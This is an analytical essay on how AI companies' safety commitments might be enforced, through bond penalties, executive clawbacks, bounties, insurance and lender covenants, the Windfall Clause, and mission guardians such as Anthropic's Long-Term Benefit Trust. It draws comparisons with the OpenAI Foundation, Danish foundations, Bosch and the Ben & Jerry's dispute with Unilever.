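Companies may also profit from issuing the bonds, because investors accept lower interest in return for the promise. Kolbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who Pays for Sustainability*, found that on average this saving exceeded the largest penalty a company could face. If so, a company could profit even from a promise it expected to break. But Feldhütter and colleagues compared the bonds with ordinary bonds from the same company on the same day, and found that the saving was smaller than the total penalty.

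The findings may differ partly because Kolbel and Lambillon looked at prices when companies first sold the bonds, while Feldhütter and colleagues looked at later trading. Berrada and colleagues found that, for 36% of the bonds, investors at first sale paid more than the bonds would have been worth even if the penalty were certain. Later trading largely corrected this overpricing within 20 days, after the companies had already received the money.

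Bondholders normally receive the penalty as higher interest. This makes the bonds more valuable, or at least slows a fall in their price, as GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* points out. Investors therefore have a reason to notice a missed target but little financial reason to help prevent one. They also rely on the borrower to confirm whether it has met the target, according to IPE, a magazine for institutional investors.

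The penalty can go to someone other than the lenders. In 62 of the bonds that Feldhütter and colleagues counted, the company must instead donate to charity or buy carbon offsets. Investors accepted interest about 0.02 percentage points lower on bonds of this kind, which suggests that some of them care a little about the promise itself.

The usual penalty of an extra 25 basis points would do little to restrain the AI company in the example. If it had $50 billion of debt, the penalty would cost it $125 million a year, or $1.25 billion over ten years. The increase would have to be nearly 1.5 percentage points, about six times the usual figure, to cost $7.3 billion over that time.

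### Executives' pay

The penalties so far fall on stockholders, but executives choose whether to release a model. A company can penalize executives by deferring part of their pay for several years and cancelling it after a breach, or by clawing back money it has already paid. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company still holds the money. It also applies to executives who have left, as long as the company still owes them deferred pay.

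The sums are smaller because the penalty needs to outweigh only the executive's personal gain. If an early release would earn a chief executive $50 million, the penalty would need to be about $185 million at the same probabilities. Much of that gain would probably come from a higher share price, so the contract has to cover shares as well as cash bonuses. Even then, the penalty may not deter a founder who is already worth billions.

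Existing clawback rules are only a partial model. A company listed in the United States must recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts it later corrects, but an unsafe AI release would not trigger that rule. From 2015, British regulators went further and required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for seven years, including for misconduct.

Boards often decide whether to take back executives' pay. The board of the American bank Wells Fargo took back tens of millions of dollars from two former executives, but only after the public learned that staff had been opening accounts without customers' permission. An AI company's directors may themselves have approved the release that broke the safety commitment, so outside arbitrators should decide whether executives lose their pay.

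### Bounties, insurers and lenders

A bounty would raise the chance of detecting a breach by paying outsiders to look for one. As a precedent, America's False Claims Act lets a private person who sues over fraud against the federal government receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. An AI company could set aside 1% of the forfeited bond for whoever proves the breach and send the rest to charity. In the example, the bounty would be $73 million of the $7.3 billion bond.

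Bounties for reporting breaches create an incentive to wait. Someone who learns of a planned release that would break the commitment could earn more by letting it happen than by stopping it, so the company should pay at least as much for a warning that prevents a breach as for a report of one that has already happened. An employee who reports a breach may also need protection from a confidentiality agreement.

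Insurers have their own money at risk. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they exploded. An AI insurer could likewise require independent safety tests and raise the premium, or refuse to renew the policy, if the company released a model without them. These terms apply to the company whoever leads it. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policy, and it can exclude the worst losses from coverage. According to International Business Times, Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident might be uninsurable. Cancelling the policy after a breach could also leave victims with nobody able to compensate them.

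A lender can make a safety commitment a condition of its loan, with the right to demand early repayment if the company breaches it. This could be a powerful threat to a company that relies on borrowed money to build data centres. But a lender mainly wants to be repaid, and releasing a model early might make that more likely. Lenders often waive broken conditions in return for a fee, so the loan agreement would need to require an outside body's consent before the lender could waive the safety condition.

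### The Windfall Clause

Most of these instruments require money soon. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a commitment that costs a young company almost nothing at first. The company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became a substantial share of the world's economic output. In the paper's illustrative version, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

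Company accounts and an official estimate of world output would determine the payment, which would leave less room for dispute than a judgement about safety. The money would go to a separate body called a distributor, which would spend it for the common good and could enforce the contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues stress that companies need to sign early. When enormous profits are still unlikely, promising to share them costs little and earns the company goodwill at once. As those profits become more likely, the promise becomes more expensive and fewer companies will make it. The same reasoning applies to a safety bond, which founders will accept more readily before they have a profitable model that might fail the test.

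A successor might argue that handing over so much money would breach directors' duties to stockholders. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a Delaware court would be very reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent recipient. They cite a case about the energy company El Paso, in which a judge thought stockholders would probably succeed in their challenge to a merger but refused to rewrite the agreement at the buyer's expense. If they are right, a charity named in a safety bond would have some protection if a successor tried to back out.

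The company could also try to evade the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole group. They argue that selling the AI to a company that had not signed would achieve little, because the proceeds would count as profit too. They worry more that a company with windfall profits might be powerful enough to defeat or corrupt the legal system. They suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

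The Windfall Clause commits the company to share its profits but leaves safety decisions to management, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it does not share control of the AI. A company could release a dangerous model, make a fortune and still comply by donating the required share. The clause would slightly weaken the motive for such a release, since the company would keep $8 billion of an extra $10 billion of profit in the 20% bracket. But the distributor would also receive more money from the release, so it would have no financial reason to object.

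### Whether the penalty would hold

American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a party for breaking the contract. The parties may agree on damages in advance, but the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. A charity would itself lose almost nothing if a model came out 60 days early, so a court could well strike out a $7.3 billion payment to it.

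Lawyers could try to avoid this by letting the company choose between waiting 60 days and paying $7.3 billion for an early release, though a court might still treat the payment as a penalty. Deferred pay may be safer, because an executive who must meet a condition before receiving money has not yet earned it. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning when it let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold payments from former partners who had joined competitors. English law is also more flexible, because since 2015 its courts have asked whether the payment for breaking a promise is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A safety charity could claim such an interest, but nobody seems to have tested the argument.

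A company that only promises to pay later may be insolvent when the payment is due. American law requires coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring land after mining, but some states let large companies back the guarantee with their own finances instead of setting money aside. Three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such guarantees outstanding. Money already in escrow is much safer, since other creditors can usually claim only the part that would have been returned to the company.

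A large bond could also attract false claims. Even a weak claim might frighten investors if it arrived just before a share sale, and the company might pay to settle it. The escrow instructions can prevent this by forbidding settlements and releasing money only after the arbitrators have ruled. They can also require claimants to pay a deposit that they lose if the arbitrators find the claim frivolous. The deposit has to be small enough for an honest employee to afford.

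Even a penalty that a court will enforce may fail if leaders treat it as the price of breaking the commitment. In one experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they thought they were paying for the extra time. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. An AI company's leaders might similarly feel entitled to release a model once they had paid $7.3 billion.

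That attitude does no harm if the penalty exceeds anything the company could gain, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. The penalty could therefore keep growing while the model remains available, which would also give the company a reason to withdraw it. A growing penalty would not help once the company had published the model's weights, so a veto protects better than a fine against that kind of release.

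### Guardians with shares

Guardians can also have money at stake, but only one of the two leading examples does. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has no economic interest in the company, and its trustees own no shares.

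The OpenAI Foundation loses money when a delay hurts the business. If holding back a model reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's share of the loss would be about $2.6 billion. Its directors would not lose this money personally, but they would have less to spend on causes such as medical research, which gives them a respectable reason to approve a release. The Foundation's warrant adds to the pressure to release because it rewards very rapid growth and costs the Foundation nothing if the share price falls. But the warrant pays out only after many years, so the Foundation would also lose if a disaster ruined the company before then. The shares may also help the Foundation pay for its own lawyers and evaluators.

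Some foundations with large stakes in a company get on well with its other investors. Fried and Reiter point to the Hershey Trust, which controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both foundations' missions fit closely with investors' interests. But an AI guardian may have to choose between its mission and investors' interests, and a large stake makes siding with investors more tempting.

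Anthropic's trustees face no such temptation, but they also gain nothing by refusing a dangerous release, so they have to rely on their own judgement and sense of duty. The company could give the trust a financial stake in whether the safety commitment is kept, but this is hard to do well. The trust would have a reason to find a breach if it received the forfeited bond, and a reason to overlook one if it were paid for each year without a breach.

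## The case for guardians with no financial interest

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, see its trustees' lack of a financial stake as a strength. The trust is a purpose trust whose five trustees elect most of the company's directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. The lawyers' 2023 explanation of the design, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is an advocate's account because they worked on the trust for Anthropic, but it is also one of the few detailed accounts available.

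### The designers' argument

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these arrangements push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. PBC status lets directors weigh the public's interests but gives the public no power over them. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company or go elsewhere, but someone harmed by a weapon that an AI model helped to build never had a contract to bargain over. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large and thought the law did not yet deal with them adequately.

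Anthropic created a trust to be what it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust holds a share that elects directors, so a director who wants to stay on the board has to satisfy trustees who gain nothing financially from an early release. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had a reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. It did not expect them to take part in everyday business.

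The design also helps when the chief executive retires and the board must choose between a candidate who would keep the safety commitment and one who promises faster growth. A board elected by investors would probably lean towards growth. Trustees don't profit from growth, and because they choose their own replacements, that should still be true 20 years later. The mission then depends less on who is chief executive and more on the trustees, and a poor group of trustees can appoint another poor group.

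Since the trustees also gain nothing by refusing a release, much depends on their attitude to risk. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a solution to a similar problem, the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott had described. He suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because she will resist the temptation to inflate. By the same logic, founders who fear an early release should look for trustees more cautious than themselves. However, a banker who cares only about inflation does too little to steady the economy after a shock, so Rogoff concluded that the best banker is stricter than the public, but only up to a point.

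### Two special shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its board has seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the final prospectus. The trust elects four directors through its single Class T share, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. The seven founders own Founder LLC, whose Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill those three seats without anyone else's support.

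The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes would be the first Anthropic's leaders had held. The trust's power has also grown. Under the 2023 plan, it began with one director out of five and was to reach three.

The company now has five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
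| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

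The two special shares give power over different decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it makes no sense to add them together like percentages of the same vote. The founders' 50.1% gives them no say over the trust's four seats, and the Class T share generally has no vote on other stockholder matters. Selling more Class A shares does not reduce either power. Amazon and Google, which Zinner reports owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, have no general vote.

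#### How the trust would stop a release

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. It also has no veto over releases. If the chief executive plans to release a model that the safety commitment would hold back, the trustees must first find out. They must then persuade their four directors to stop the release, or replace those who refuse, and the four must outvote the other three. This could take days or weeks, while the company could release a finished model in an afternoon.

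The trustees have some rights to information. Under the 2023 terms, they could request whatever they reasonably needed, although the company could withhold confidential customer information or refuse a clearly unreasonable expense. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force just before the listing also required the company to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

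The trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority of one, so a single empty seat can remove its majority. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had elected, resigned from the board in May 2026, and loops reported in early October that the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, so the trust had lost its majority through its own inaction. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. For more than four months, he could have decided any vote that split the board along those lines, although there is no sign that one did. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats now needs an additional approval. If that approval were withheld, the trust could again have only three directors in place.

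The ban on financial interests applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and a director chosen by the trust, held 9,410 share units. They were worth about $840,000 at the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for the listing week. A charitable fund that Hastings set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. These sums may not sway a man as rich as Hastings, but the directors who would vote on a release stand to gain from a higher share price, and the trustees can only offset that by choosing directors carefully.

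### Choosing and removing trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now appoint new trustees by majority vote, Zinner reports, and serve one-year terms that their colleagues can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making appointments. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice gives management a chance to object, though not to veto, before the trustees decide.

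Annual terms make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague, since three of the five can decline to renew her. Morley and colleagues presented this as accountability, because it forces trustees to reassess one another often. But a trustee who keeps raising unwelcome concerns also depends on the others to keep her seat. The two 2023 accounts mention no procedure for dismissing a single trustee mid-term.

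The 2023 trust agreement allowed the company, and groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough, to sue careless trustees. Those stockholders would profit from an early release, so they are more likely to sue trustees who block one than trustees who allow one. Delaware's purpose trust law would have let the founders give a safety charity the right to sue as well.

### Who can change the trust

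The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Without that limit, the trustees could later have changed the trust's powers with the agreement of directors they had elected. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

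The designers called this last route a failsafe. Investors are alarmed by guardians whom nobody can dismiss, and Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the people in that position at Ben & Jerry's could do "whatever they wanted". Anthropic also considered the trust an experiment that might need correcting. It set the required supermajority to increase as the trust gained power, because it expected experience to reduce the need for changes while the stakes rose.

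Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, challenged this arrangement in a 2024 essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. He argued that the company therefore hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The best reply is that a large supermajority is hard to assemble, particularly when some of the biggest investors hold shares without votes. The strength of that reply depends on the percentage required, which neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave in 2023. A 60% threshold might be easy to reach, while a 90% threshold might be nearly impossible. Without the percentage, researchers who joined the company because of the trust could not estimate *s*, the term in the compliance condition for the chance that the arrangement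 survives.

By October 2026 outsiders could read the company's charter, and loops found nothing in it that let stockholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which could let stockholders rewrite the trust even though the charter protected its share. That agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might limit the trust's choice of directors.

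The 2023 rules predate the listing, and the votes required now may differ. Fried and Reiter's May 2026 description of the trust also predates the founders' share. If the override counts general votes, nobody can assemble a supermajority without the founders, because they hold 50.1%.

### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

The founders themselves could use such an override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

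The founders and employees cannot overrule the trust in an ordinary election, because only the holder of the Class T share can elect or remove the trust's four directors. If the trustees are united, the founders and employees can override them only by changing the trust's powers or abolishing it.

Employees could help with that in two ways. Their Class E shares carry votes on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". If those matters include changes to the trust, the founders and employees may be able to approve them together, which would make Mowshowitz right. Employees who own Class A shares could also help the founders reach a supermajority. Financial Express reports that each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% for all seven. With the Class F share, the founders hold roughly 61% of the vote.

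If an override required 75% of the general vote, the founders would need another 14 percentage points, or a little over a third of the Class A votes they do not already hold. At 85%, they would need about three-fifths of those votes. Employees might supply much of what the founders need at 75% but would probably struggle to supply what they need at 85%.

Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible, but it depends on the exact amendment rule. If he is right, the trust restrains an outside chief executive or a hostile investor better than it restrains the founders. That is a serious gap, because founders who change their minds pose the same risk as new leaders and are the most likely to have the staff's support.

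### As the founders leave

A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. While all seven remain, four can control it. If the remaining founders cannot reach a majority, the share is generally voted the same way as the Class A shares, according to Popular AI. Public investors could therefore decide the vote if four founders remained and split two against two.

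Each departure concentrates power in the founders who stay. When three remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote, even if the other five founders would have disagreed. Once only two remain, that voting share lapses after about 18 months.

Class A holders will then elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The Standard reports that the board will also split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only one group will come up for election each year. If each group contained one of the stockholders' three seats, a new investor would have to win votes at three annual meetings to fill all three, and the trust's directors would still outnumber the stockholders' directors.

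The trust gains no seats when the founders' share lapses. But it would no longer face a united bloc that controls the general vote, and the trust's directors would probably have hired the chief executive. Mowshowitz is right that the trust would become the most powerful body in the company, but saying it would "run" the company goes too far. Popular AI notes that the October filing gives the trust no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

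The trust would also lose the founders' protection. While the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, outside investors cannot use an override based on that vote without their agreement. Once the founders no longer hold that majority, investors might be able to. The founders' own shares will help protect the trust only if they keep them. The seven founders together held about 22% of the Class A stock after the offering, enough to block any change that needs 80% of it. But they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, and if they give away that much of their stock, they will have between 4% and 5% left. The recipients could vote the donated shares themselves or sell them to investors who want to end the trust.

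Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of the Class T share. The Standard reports that even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. The remaining safeguard would be little more than a public benefit corporation's loose duty to balance competing interests.

### What the trustees know about AI

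The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research organisation on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. The chairman, Neil Buddy Shah, led a global health charity, and two others also ran charities. Christiano left in 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. Later recruits include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

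The trust's choice of directors partly supports his view. Besides Hastings, its directors by October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee.

A defender could reply that trustees need judgement and independence more than technical skill, because they choose directors and do not evaluate models. They can ask the company for information and resources, which could include expert advice. Someone who has run a drug company has also had to decide whether trial evidence justifies selling a product that might kill people. This is a fair reply, but trustees still have to recognise a director who will see through a weak safety case, and that may be hard if none of them could do so themselves. A trustee without technical knowledge may also depend on the company's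 own researchers, who work for the chief executive, to explain why a test result is alarming.

### How independent agencies protect their members

Governments have long given some decisions to people who are supposed to resist pressure. At the Federal Reserve, which Bernanke led for eight years, a governor's full term lasts 14 years. A governor who has served one cannot be reappointed, so she has little reason to please anyone as it ends. The president may remove a governor only for cause, which traditionally means misconduct or neglect, not disagreement over interest rates. The Federal Reserve also funds itself, mostly from interest on the bonds it owns, so Congress cannot punish it by cutting its budget.

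Anthropic's trustees have weaker protection on each count. They need their colleagues' approval every year to stay in office. If the 2023 failsafe survives, a large enough majority of stockholders can reduce the trust's powers without giving a reason. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees also rely on the company for resources, and in a dispute the company could contest which expenses are reasonable. Anthropic could appoint each trustee for a single term of perhaps eight years, allow dismissal only for misconduct that an arbitrator has confirmed, and put several years of funding for the trust into an account that management can't control. Longer terms would make a bad appointment harder to correct, which is why the designers wanted short ones.

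Legal protection also depends on who interprets it. In 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, for cause, citing allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. She sued to keep her post. If a company could decide what counted as misconduct by a trustee, it could easily remove one.

Research on central banks gives some idea of how much formal rules achieve. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared central banks' legal independence with inflation in dozens of countries. Greater independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the better predictor of inflation was how often the head of the central bank changed. The economist Adam Posen later argued that even the link in rich countries might be misleading, because places with a strong lobby against inflation tend to have both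 independent central banks and stable prices. For a trust, the finding on turnover suggests paying attention to how long outspoken trustees keep their seats.

A central bank's goal is also easier to monitor. Anyone can look up the inflation rate and see whether the bank has met its target. Trustees who are supposed to balance profit against the long-term good of humanity could fail for years before outsiders noticed.

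### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, foundations control many large companies. These foundations have no owners, and their boards often choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has about 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of its stock. According to a widely quoted figure from Danish research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

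Control by a foundation does not seem to hurt profits much. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that companies listed in Copenhagen with foundation owners performed at least as well as the rest. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann later found that foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. That supports the designers' preference for independent trustees, though we can't tell from company performance whether independence also protects a mission.

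The survival figures probably overstate the benefit of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the comparison leaves out many businesses that failed early. Many foundations' charters also discourage or forbid a sale, while an ordinary company may disappear from the statistics because its owners sold it at a good price. Researchers can adjust for a company's age, size and industry, but they cannot easily adjust for differences between founders who prefer to endow a foundation and those who prefer to sell.

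A more basic objection is that these foundations seldom have to choose between their mission and the company's profits. Part of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated purpose is to provide a stable basis for the business, and it funds its scientific grants from the company's earnings. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had collapsed, the foundation demanded faster changes to the company's board. Less than a month after the dispute became public, the chairman and six other directors had left and the foundation's chairman had taken over. A guardian with enough votes can clearly replace a board quickly, but the foundation was trying to improve the company's commercial performance, which other investors also had reason to want.

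The German engineering company Bosch is a closer parallel to Anthropic because it separates voting power from financial interest. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the stock but has no votes. A separate trust company has about 93% of the votes and almost none of the stock, and its members include senior figures from Bosch itself. The arrangement has lasted since the 1960s, through several changes of chief executive, so control can stay separate from investors' money for a long time. But Bosch has needed outside investors much less than an AI company does, and its guardians have never had to hold back its most profitable product because it might be too dangerous to sell.

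## The case for letting investors remove the guardians

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, giving way because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians can harm investors and defeat their own purpose at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

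### Guardians who answer to nobody

Ordinary directors have reason to avoid expensive mistakes because they can be dismissed and are paid in shares. Fried and Reiter describe guardians who choose their own colleagues and successors as "agents without principals". These guardians face neither pressure, and their mission is too open-ended for anyone to tie their pay to results. They may approve every release to avoid conflict, or they may spend investors' money on a personal cause or a gesture that backfires.

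Under this argument, not every loss to investors is a failure. If the guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended. It clearly fails when the guardians cost investors money and also set back the mission by their own understanding of it.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose self-appointed guardians could override investors in pursuit of a mission sharply at odds with profit. At OpenAI, the guardians dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. Anthropic's guardians have yet to face a comparable fight. Ben & Jerry's was the first to have such guardians, and the argument relies mostly on its history.

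### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after selling shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted potential buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and became its only stockholder.

To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission. Its chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board would not go away: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." His remark appears in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the foundation filed with the independent directors in their lawsuit against Unilever.

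The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and chose their own successors. Unilever could remove one of these nine only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

The agreement gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. The board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. It also directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and every Ben & Jerry's employee reported, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive.

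The merger agreement also stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage, and it entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction. But that right belonged to the company, which Unilever owned, and the agreement did not clearly specify who could exercise it against Unilever on the company's behalf.

### Two decades without open conflict

For about 20 years the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever kept the factory open after the directors objected that closing it would violate the social mission. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief adds that the directors resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ones. It also says Unilever paid the Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years.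 The merger agreement required charitable contributions for only the first ten years.

These achievements are modest, and the evidence for some comes from one side of a lawsuit. Still, they suggest that guardians with limited powers could influence an unwilling owner without going to court.

### The decision on Israel

Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to stop selling in Israeli settlements in the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in particular places, so he could not stop selling in the territories and continue selling in Israel.

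On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had a sentence added saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position.

Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, according to Fried and Reiter. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

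Nobody knows how much of this the Ben & Jerry's dispute caused. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time. In January 2022 it also angered investors with a failed £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business. That bid may help explain why its chief executive announced his retirement later that year.

Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had tried to end his sales, but after the settlement he could continue them without anyone renewing his licence.

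### The lawsuits

The independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022, arguing that it had no right to transfer the Israeli business without their consent. In August a federal judge refused to block the transfer while the case continued. He found that the directors had not shown irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement stated that a breach would cause it. Founders cannot assume that a court will grant an injunction because their contract gives them a right to one.

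The two sides settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by Mittal. Unilever had to approve the groups, but it could not unreasonably withhold its approval. It later promised $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever then rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that the refusal was reasonable.

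The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking donations and four statements about Gaza. They later also accused it of suppressing criticism of President Trump and forcing out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

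### A new owner

In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Fried and Reiter think Unilever may have separated the brands partly to escape the independent directors.

Magnum rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws within days. It limited independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its own code of conduct. Fried and Reiter report that the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief instead describes the whole episode as a removal. By early 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left. Magnum reportedly plans to appoint an independent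 chair, who will then choose new directors.

The merger agreement bars the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors request it. The former directors argue that Magnum broke this rule by declaring them ineligible. Unilever calls the changes a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum told Marrow that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

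On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors had warned in their brief that this reading would leave only the owner, or the chief executive it appoints, to enforce the owner's promises. The judge allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules and to sue in their own right over payments that Unilever had allegedly missed. The court has therefore not yet decided the central question about December 2025.

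Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and in September Magnum alleged that she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### What lasted and what did not

Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun to ask whether the structure was built to last. It did last a long time for a corporate promise. The board's rights remained in force for two decades after the founders' control ended, under several Unilever chief executives. Then a new owner changed the rules on who could hold those rights.

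The merger agreement protected directors from dismissal, but it did not clearly limit the owner's power to set new qualifications for them. The courts may yet decide that the ban on removal also covers new qualifications. Founders of an AI company could avoid this dispute by requiring the guardians' consent to any change in their terms, qualifications or code of conduct.

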